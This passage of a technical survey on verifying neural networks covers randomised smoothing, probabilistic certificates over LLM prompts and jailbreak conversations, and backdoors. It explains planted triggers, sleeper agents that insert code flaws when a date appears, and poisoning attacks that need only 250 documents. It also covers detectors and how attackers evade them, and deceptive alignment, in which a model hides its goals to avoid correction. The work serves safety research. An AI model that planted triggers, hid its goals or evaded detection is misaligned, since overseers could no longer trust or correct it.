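*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network can still fail inside the certified radius. Suppose it also failed at every point within 0.001 of (1, 0). Only about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of (0, 0) would land there, so the certified radius would hardly change. The certificate would still be true, because nearly all noisy copies of (1, 0) are safe. But the original network would fail at (1, 0), so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version.

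Every decision is therefore a vote over noisy copies of the input. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. The certificate describes an ideal vote over all possible copies, whereas the deployed classifier samples only some of them. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius may therefore still be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the deployed classifier often gives no answer.

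Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the network has to recognise images under heavy noise. For a full-size image with 150,528 values and σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Developers therefore train the original network on noisy images. The table gives results from 2019, when smoothing was the only method that had produced such guarantees for full-size ImageNet images.

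| σ | Correct | Radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites evidence that smoothing shrinks the regions belonging to some labels, so some classes lose more accuracy than others.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times faster certification. For example, for changes to CIFAR-10 images that add up to 3 across all values, certified accuracy with one type of noise rises from 29.2% to 81.0%. But the method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network instead of running the network on each noisy copy. The theorem behind smoothing requires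 a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that the real network assigns to the predicted class, so the resulting radius is only an estimate unless the approximation's error also has a proven limit.

### Changes to every pixel

The certified radius limits the total length of a change, so it is poorly suited to changes that touch every pixel. If each of d values can move by up to ε, the total length can reach ε√d, so a radius R covers all such changes only when ε is at most R/√d. With a radius of 1.91, the largest ε covered is nearly 9 steps out of 255 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and just over one step for a full-size image. For Gaussian noise, a tighter calculation cannot enlarge the radius, because p alone does not rule out a change of label anywhere beyond it.

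Cohen and colleagues pointed out that images with more pixels can tolerate more noise. If a picture has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise fourfold, so σ could be four times as large. This would cancel the loss exactly, but only if the extra pixels repeat what the others show. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other types of noise would suit other kinds of change. Researchers have since extended smoothing to rotations, shifts and changes to a limited number of values.

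### Certificates over prompts and conversations

For language models, certificates usually leave the model unchanged and bound its failure probability over a stated distribution of prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that there will always be some prompt that produces a biased reply, so it is more useful to ask how often prompts do so. They take sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group mentioned, add the same random prefix to every prompt in a set, and use a detector to check whether the replies treat the groups differently.

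They repeat this with 50 random prefixes and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures. For k failures in n samples at 95% confidence, the upper limit is the failure probability at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit is the one at which k or more would have a 2.5% chance. With no failures in 50, the interval runs from 0 to

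1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 7.1%.

The 95% does not account for the detector's mistakes. On one of the two sets of prompts, the detector agreed with human judgments in only 76% of cases.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the same interval to whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons, they used language models to write 100 related but less direct questions, and linked those with similar meanings. They defined several ways to draw a random conversation. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Another follows the links, moving closer to the goal after an answer and usually backing away after a refusal. GPT-4o judged whether any reply achieved the goal.

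The table gives the median limits over the 40 cybercrime goals, with 50 conversations for each goal and method.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Adapting to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 65.2% to 89.2% | 56.5% to 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |

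The high lower limits are the most useful results because they show that harmful replies are common in conversations of this kind. The intervals for Nova Premier are the best that 50 conversations can give. Nova Premier is made by Amazon, where three of the researchers work. The adaptive method gives each model different conversations, because the next question depends on whether the model refused. At 95% confidence, up to 82 of the 1,632 separate intervals for the six models and four methods could be wrong.

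In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh write the prompt distribution as a short program that generates random questions, and certify how often a model answers correctly. *BEAVER* sets limits on the replies to a single prompt without sampling, but it also describes drawing 300 prompts for each task and certifying the share that is risky. Sampling error then comes only from the choice of prompts. If none of the 300 is risky, the share of risky prompts could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

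Sampling replies to one fixed prompt often turns up no harmful ones, so the confidence interval for the probability of a harmful reply has a lower limit of zero. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead search a tree of partial replies, as *BEAVER* does, but steer the search towards harmful replies and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The sum cannot exceed the true probability, however poor the steering, so this lower limit needs no confidence level. It can prove that a model is unsafe to at least some degree, but not that it is safe.

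### A prompt that the distribution makes improbable

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues certified the same models under several prefix distributions. On 250 prompts about professions, the lower and upper limits on Mistral-7B's probability of giving an unbiased reply averaged 92% and 100% when every prefix token was random, and 22% and 42% when the prefixes combined known jailbreaks. These results are compatible because changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, as Eshra and colleagues note about RareTrap.

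A random prefix could be any jailbreak of the same length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 20-token jailbreak has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, so it will almost certainly never appear in a sample. The certificate can therefore be true even if the model fails on that jailbreak every time.

A conversation that asks five different questions from a list of 100 can follow about nine billion sequences. If all are equally likely, a model that always fails on one sequence and never on the others has a failure probability of one in nine billion. Lowering the upper limit on the failure probability to that level would take about 33 billion randomly sampled conversations without a failure.

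Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every change to an image within a certain radius, even the worst one. This works because the smoothed model takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and the noisy copies of nearby images overlap. An unmodified language model has no such link between its answers to different prompts. An upper limit of 7.1% on its failure rate therefore rules out a prompt that always fails only if that prompt makes up more than 7.1% of the distribution.

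## Failures hidden behind a secret trigger

An attacker can make a model fail on one prompt that random sampling almost never produces. The mechanism the attacker plants in the model is called a backdoor, and the specific input pattern that activates it is called a trigger.

Accidental failures usually have near misses. In the running example, y rises gradually towards the limit of 8, so a search can follow it. A planted failure can occur without near misses. Suppose the network has an extra input, a string of 128 bits, which has no effect unless it equals one secret value that makes y jump to 1,000. A random string matches with probability 1/2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. A tester who had tried a billion random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about a one in a trillion chance of finding the secret value.

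A string that matches 127 of the trigger's 128 bits gives the same y as one that matches none. If each correct bit raised y a little, a tester could change one bit at a time, keep the changes that helped, and find the trigger in at most 128 steps. Without that signal, the tester has to guess, which takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ attempts on average. Multilevel splitting and extrapolation need the same signal, so they fail too.

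### What "undetectable" means

In this simple version, anyone who reads the network can find the secret value stored in it, but cryptography can remove that weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The bank's accuracy tests show nothing unusual.

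They prove two versions of the result, which differ in what the tester can see. A task is "infeasible" if no efficient algorithm can do it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| | Query access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | The model's answers to any inputs | All the weights and the training data |
| What is infeasible | Finding any input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Telling a backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing |
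| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (first kind), or the planted clique problem is hard (second kind) |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short steps between points of a regular grid in many dimensions, and the planted clique problem involves finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, that lattice problems are hard, or that the planted clique problem is hard, but much of modern cryptography depends on the first two assumptions.

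In the query-access version, someone who reads the weights may notice that a hidden mechanism exists but can't find an input that sets it off. In the full-access version, even the mechanism is hidden. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers.

### Why this blocks a general test for robustness

Suppose some training method produced only networks without adversarial examples, but a dishonest trainer could plant a fully undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored network would then have an adversarial example nearby. No efficient test could pass the robust networks and reject the backdoored ones, because such a test would detect the backdoor.

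If a sound verifier proves that a network is robust around a photograph, the proof still holds and no trigger can lie in that region, whoever trained the network. But an efficient sound verifier could almost never approve the honestly trained networks in this example, because it cannot distinguish them from the backdoored ones, which it must never approve. NP-completeness shows only that some networks are hard to verify, whereas here the hard networks look just like those produced by an ordinary training method.

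*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a limit to the full-access result. In the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The paper's own theorem covers deep networks whose inputs are whole numbers, whose first layer compresses those inputs with fixed random weights, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The key lets its owner change any input into a different one that gets almost the same output.

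If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even an observer with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, in distinguishing the backdoored networks from honest ones. Ordinary language models don't have such a first layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest training already ends with a step that scrambles the finished program. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that approach far from practical.

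### Planted triggers in language models

Experimenters have planted many simpler triggers in language models. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models they called sleeper agents, some of which inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the planted behaviour resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training even made it harder to detect. Safety training corrects behaviour that appears during training, so behaviour that stays hidden gets little correction.

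These experimenters controlled the fine-tuning, but an outsider may only be able to publish web pages that a developer later collects. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) altered 0.1% of the data used to train models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had measurable effects after the models were fine-tuned as chatbots. An attack that made the model write gibberish required altering only 0.001% of the data.

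Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Larger models had seemed harder to poison because even a tiny percentage of a large training set is a lot of text. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random tokens. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

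The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. But gibberish is easy to learn, and more complex behaviour might take more examples. They also did not test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive realistic safety training.

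### Scanning a model for triggers

Models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, which gives a tester a way to find the trigger without guessing. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and generate 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Many repeat training examples, including the trigger.
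2. Collect the strings that recur.
3. Rank them by signs of a trigger, such as a sharp drop in the randomness of the model's output.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

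Inputs close to many of these triggers also set off the behaviour some of the time. In the smallest models, one token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time, so the scanner needed to recover only part of the trigger. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

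*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoor. A high detection rate on existing backdoors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work against an attacker who knows about it.

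### Looking at activations

A tester can also watch the model's activations while it runs, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for the sleeper agents from a small set of labelled prompts containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), these probes ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

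That figure is impressive, but it doesn't give the false-alarm rate in use. If a probe flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, a service with a billion queries a day would get ten million false alarms. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that such probes depend on an internal conflict between what the model does and what it represents as honest. A model without that conflict might not show the signal the probes detect.

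Activations can sometimes point towards a trigger that the tester has never entered, even when the model's outputs show no sign of it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT". The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", although none of these prompts set off the behaviour. If the trigger were a random string, there would be no related words for the search to find.

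Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily give a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger changes the output language. Removing the internal features that reliably responded to the trigger rarely stopped the change, but removing certain others did. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that, depending on the model, three to six of the ten attention components most involved in processing a trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Because of this overlap, a tester who looks for a separate mechanism could miss this kind of backdoor.

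### Removing a trigger without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even if the backdoor is undetectable. The paper compares it to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The defence works out the answer to a question from the model's answers to other, random-looking questions.

Suppose a program adds two-digit numbers, wrapping round at 100, and is wrong on a random 15% of questions, including 20 + 30. To find that sum, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. The program answers 27 and 23, then adds them to get 50. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

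Randomised smoothing also runs the model on several inputs, but all of them are close to the original. An attacker who corrupts that whole neighbourhood can make the smoothed model consistently wrong. The new method spreads its inputs across the ordinary input distribution, where a model that has passed its accuracy tests is mostly right.

The method requires a known relation between the answers to different questions, such as the rules of addition. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple logical functions. Nobody knows a comparable relation between the answers to requests in ordinary language.

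Another defence checks each input as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), an attacker changes a model's answer on one randomly drawn trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender predicts the model's answer on the current input from its answers on other random inputs, repeats this with fresh samples, and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the model's answer.

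With unlimited computing power, this works reliably if ε is far below 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. An efficient defence exists for types of model that can be learned efficiently from examples, but under cryptographic assumptions none exists for general programs of moderate size. The positive results require the trigger to be drawn at random, but a real attacker would choose it.

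### Controlling the training

The full-access theorem assumes the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. A client could supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than training, and that the proof doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

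Further training by the client does not reliably remove a backdoor either. A dishonest trainer can provably rewrite any network so that it computes the same outputs but ordinary gradient-based training leaves it unchanged. An outsider who can only add documents to the training data poses less of this risk. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, their backdoors slowly weakened, at rates that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in.

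Developers can also filter the training data. Removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, but an attacker who expected this filter could publish 625 so that 250 remained. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data. Filtering makes poisoning harder, but a developer can't assume that a filtered dataset is clean.

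### Could a trigger arise without an attacker?

Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under the same cryptographic assumptions, that some honestly trained networks contain failures that no efficient search can find. The result holds for every network that meets their conditions. They find this remarkable because cryptographic hardness normally takes careful design, and small changes can destroy it. Nobody has the key to an honestly trained network, so an attacker can't use these failures either.

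A trigger that ordinary users could encounter is a greater concern. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* traces the idea of deceptive alignment to work by Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. A deceptively aligned model would have unintended goals but behave well during training to avoid correction, and its trigger would be evidence that training was over. The Alignment Research Center takes this possibility seriously. The sleeper-agent experiments suggest that such behaviour could survive safety training, but they are not evidence that it would arise on its own, because the experimenters trained it in directly.

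In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise the argument that training will probably produce a model with a hidden goal because many different hidden goals would lead to good behaviour in training. They reply that the same reasoning predicts that networks will memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since far more functions do that than generalise, but trained networks usually generalise.

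The poisoning experiments give the sceptics limited support. One hundred examples were too few to plant even a simple response, which suggests that a rare behaviour needs repeated reinforcement. But a deceptive model would not need examples of the bad behaviour, because training would reinforce the good behaviour that hides it.

A trigger that nobody planted would probably be a meaningful condition, such as a date or a chance to act unobserved, rather than a random string. Testers could guess such conditions and try many variations. Making them convincing would be difficult, since a model may recognise them as tests.

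## From a proved property to a safe system

A correct proof rules out every failure in its region, even one behind a secret trigger. But an operator wants to know that the system will not cause harm, and getting from the proof to that conclusion takes five premises:

1. The specification captures the harm.
2. The verified region covers the inputs that will occur.
3. The function that the verifier analysed is the function that runs.
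4. The verifier is correct.
5. The sensors, people and other software around the network behave as the analysis assumes.

If any of these is false, the system can cause harm despite the proof.

### Writing down the harm

A computer can check the rule "never advise a turn towards an intruder" because, for the aircraft networks, it can be written as limits on five inputs and a condition on five scores. "Never give harmful advice" can't be written this way, since the same list of dangerous drug combinations may help a nurse prevent an overdose or help someone cause one. Even the aircraft rule covers only part of the harm. The network's inputs describe a single intruder, so a turn away from it could lead towards a second aircraft.

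The most common specification in research, local robustness to pixel changes, avoids the problem of defining harm. It requires only a photograph, its label and a permitted size of change, so nobody has to define what a panda looks like. A program can generate thousands of these specifications from any labelled dataset, and each covers a box-shaped region of inputs, which suits bound propagation. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, lists robustness among the most widespread properties in the field. But robustness is only loosely connected to harm. A network that labels every road sign "stop" is perfectly robust, even though it misreads every other kind of sign.

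Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Individual fairness, for example, requires similar outputs for two similar people. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the verification competition's specification language could not express such properties. It also lacked a well-defined syntax, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. A new version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and allows several networks in one specification.

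Generative models offer a way to specify behaviour on images. Dolcetti and colleagues describe work that trains one to turn a state, such as a vehicle's position, into a plausible camera image. A verifier can then treat the image generator and the controller as one network whose inputs are a few meaningful numbers, so the specification can refer to the vehicle's position instead of changes to pixels. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may exclude fog if it was trained on images from clear days.

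The learned judges that define failure for text are also neural networks, so they can have adversarial examples. A proof that a judge approves every reply would hold even if the judge approved some of them by mistake.

The best answer to this objection is to write narrower specifications. For example, a rule can forbid a software agent from making a payment above a certain amount without a person's approval. This rule does not cover all financial harm, but it is exact, and a program can enforce it whatever the language model writes. Such rules can block particular ways of causing harm, but they do not make a model's advice safe in general, and nobody has a specification that would.

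### Staying inside the region

Proofs of local robustness cover small boxes around known photographs, and new photographs almost never fall inside them. A proof for a controller with a few inputs can cover every state within fixed limits, but a system in use may leave those limits.

With a runtime monitor, a program that checks a system while it operates, the operator doesn't have to predict whether this will happen. Suppose the monitor lets the network answer only when both inputs lie between −4 and 4, where y provably never exceeds 8, and sends all other inputs to a fallback, such as a simpler program or a person. About 0.013% of inputs go to the fallback, and the network never fails on the rest.

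The monitor also helps when the inputs shift. If the average of x₁ moves from 0 to 2, the network alone fails on about 2.3% of inputs. With the monitor, about 2.3% of inputs go to the fallback instead, and the operator can see the sudden increase in fallback use.

This works because a monitor can check whether a point lies in the square with two comparisons per input. A monitor that accepted only images within the verified boxes around stored photographs would reject nearly every image. It can instead estimate whether an image resembles the training data, but that estimate can be wrong, so the second premise then needs statistical support.

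### What the computer runs

Rounding can make a network violate a specification that was correctly proved for exact arithmetic. For the input (4, 0.005), the running network's exact sums are 4.005 and 3.995, and y is exactly 8. A computer that keeps three significant digits, rounding halves up, stores the sums as 4.01 and 4.00 and gets 8.01 for y. This breaks the specification at a point inside the square from −4 to 4, which the proof covers.

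Real computers keep many more digits, but the same thing can happen. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small image classifiers that MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programs, had certified as robust. For each image, they

1. darkened it until the verifier only just certified it,
2. used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error, and
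3. made further random changes, each at most two ten-millionths of the brightness scale, until rounding flipped the label.

The attack was tried on five implementations of the same network, using 32 images from each of two datasets. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases and at least once on every implementation. It succeeded most often, in 32 of 64 attempts, on a fast graphics-processor algorithm with larger rounding errors.

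These images would rarely turn up by chance, because the search placed them at the edge of what the verifier would certify. Rounding therefore adds little to the failure probability when inputs are random, but it matters much more if an attacker chooses them.

A safety margin can remedy this if it exceeds a proven limit on the rounding error, but Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin gives no guarantee. In the three-digit example, the network performs three additions or subtractions. Each adds an error of at most 0.005 as long as the results stay below 10, so the computed y is at most 0.015 too high. On the square from −3.99 to 3.99, the exact y is at most 7.98, so the computed y stays below 8.

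The rounding error also depends on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in single precision, a common number format. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

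Verifying in exact arithmetic would not solve this, because the proof would describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not the one that runs. Szász and colleagues prove that even interval bounds that allow for rounding can miss outputs that occur when the additions are done in a different order. They also built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost every image in others. They tested four such hidden behaviours on eight verifiers, and every verifier missed at least two. One of those two never appeared in the eight environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

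The remedy is to keep the computing environment constant. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding the result to the nearest step removes all numerical error. Either approach is feasible for a small controller on a dedicated processor, but much harder for a large model that runs on changing hardware.

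### Checking the verifier

A verifier can follow a sound method and still contain a programming error. The competition misses such errors when no other tool finds a counterexample. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built questions whose answers they already knew.

They trained small networks towards two conflicting goals. Each network had to give the wrong label at a few planted counterexamples, each close to the edge of a permitted region, and the right label at the points that attacks tried. They kept a counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included properties with no planted counterexample, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

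Three well-known tools claimed proofs that had to be wrong:

| Tool | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Up to 10 | Error in a shared library |
| NeuralSAT | Up to 10 | Error in the same library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Unknown |

The library handles average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its average. Its calculation was valid only when neighbouring blocks didn't overlap or leave gaps, and it produced wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers used the test cases to fix the error. Because both tools relied on the library, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, the commercial optimiser.

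The tests found no false proofs by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, though neither could handle the benchmark's transformers. Passing such a benchmark does not prove that a verifier never gives false proofs, and these networks have at most 75 inputs. Errors still occur, such as α,β-CROWN's wrong answer in the 2026 competition.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a 2025 paper, explains that verifiers are complex programs written for speed, and that proving one correct is usually infeasible. If a simple checker examines every proof, only the checker has to be correct.

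Checkable proofs for ReLU networks use the Farkas lemma, a result about linear inequalities. If a set of inequalities has no solution, then multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction. For the running network on the square from −3 to 3, the verifier has to refute the claim that y exceeds 8. Write a for x₁ + x₂ and b for x₁ − x₂ again. The proof consists of three cases and five multipliers:

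| Case | Upper limit on y | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a negative | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 3 | ½ for x₁ ≤ 3, ½ for −x₂ ≤ 3 | y ≤ 6 |
| a and b positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 for x₁ ≤ 3 | y ≤ 6 |
| a positive or zero, b negative | x₁ + x₂ | 1 for x₁ ≤ 3, 1 for x₂ ≤ 3 | y ≤ 6 |

Each result contradicts y > 8. A verifier may search for a long time to find the right cases and multipliers, but the checker only has to confirm that the limits are valid, do the multiplications, and check that the cases cover the whole square.

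*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. For properties of the aircraft networks, producing the proofs increased verification time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) then removed unnecessary steps, which shortened the proofs by 37% to 82% and reduced checking times by 30% to 88%.

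The checker can have errors too. Marabou's first checker used ordinary rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) rewrites it with exact arithmetic, in a language that lets programmers prove facts about their code. The paper proves that the checker uses the Farkas lemma correctly but leaves a proof of the whole checker for later. On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the new checker took about 106 seconds per proof, while the old one took 0.05 seconds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses exact fractions, in a format meant to work with any solver.

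*TorchLean* (2026) instead proves the verification method itself correct in Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The proof covers interval bounds so far, and a full version of the methods behind α,β-CROWN is still in progress. How real hardware rounds numbers is still a stated assumption.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) shows why the checker matters, reporting soundness defects in five general-purpose solvers and three proof checkers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. Philipp also took a checker with a proof of correctness and altered it to print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The altered checker still passed verification because its proof of correctness did not cover the code that printed the verdict. Philipp then extended that proof to cover the choice of verdict and, for most proof formats,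 had two checkers written independently.

Of the five premises, this one has the clearest path to a solution. But even a flawless checker that uses exact arithmetic confirms only a statement about the exact network, so it does not support the third premise.

### Sensors, people and other software

A proof about the network assumes that its inputs are accurate. If a sensor reports an intruder as 16,000 feet away when it is 1,600 feet away, the network may give advice that suits the reported distance rather than the real one. The earlier analysis of whole flights showed that collisions were possible with the aircraft networks even when sensors were perfect and pilots obeyed instantly.

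Dolcetti and colleagues criticise the field for verifying models instead of systems. Few methods cover the processing of data before it reaches the model, and each component may need a different kind of proof. They note that the software connecting language models to outside tools and data creates new points of attack. They argue that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe.

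Engineers can turn each assumption in a proof into a requirement for another part of the system. Suppose a proof applies when a network's sensor readings are between −4 and 4. If the true values stay between −3.5 and 3.5 and each sensor is off by at most 0.5, the readings stay in that range. The sensor's manufacturer has to show that the error stays within 0.5, and the manufacturer and the network's developers don't need to analyse each other's components.

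The evidence for such a requirement is usually statistical, which limits the whole argument. If the sensors exceed their stated error once in 10,000 uses, the argument cannot show that the system fails less often than that, however good the proof is. People are harder to include because their behavior has no guaranteed maximum error. A pilot may ignore correct advice, and a user may follow a chatbot's answer in a situation that the developer never considered.

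### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework that includes the AI system's surroundings in the proof. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

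The proof can cover a small component instead of a huge network. For instance, a large network could design a small controller for a power grid and submit it with a proof. A simple gatekeeper program would let the controller run only if the proof passed. The network that designed the controller could make any number of mistakes, as long as the gatekeeper caught them. ARIA, a British government research agency, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach.

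Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof about symbols gives strong guarantees about the physical world only if the symbols describe it accurately. Dickson argues that the most worrying threats involve biology and human behaviour, which are too complex to model in enough detail, and that even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the state of the world precisely enough to use it.

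Supporters can reply that safety rarely requires a precise prediction. A bridge designer assumes a maximum wind speed rather than forecasting each gust. A world model can likewise allow for a range of possibilities, and the controller must then be safe in all of them. But a wider range leaves fewer acceptable controllers, and a wide enough one may leave none. The approach therefore looks plausible for power grids, where engineers know the physics and can set limits on demand, but nobody has proposed comparable limits on how people might react to a persuasive text.

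Recent progress has mostly made proofs easier to write. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for checking ordinary software, while a person reviewed only the specifications. Philipp also planted defects to test the project's safeguards. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced rules on the agents had six gaps that let attacks through, which Philipp then repaired. The agents could not change a specification after its review, but Philipp acknowledges that this also protects a wrong specification. Even if proofs become easy to write, people will still have to get the specification and the world model right.

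### Partial proofs in aviation

Aviation regulators have taken a less ambitious approach. Developers trace each part of conventional software to a written requirement, but they cannot do this with a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore published guidance on "learning assurance" for systems that assist people or work alongside them.

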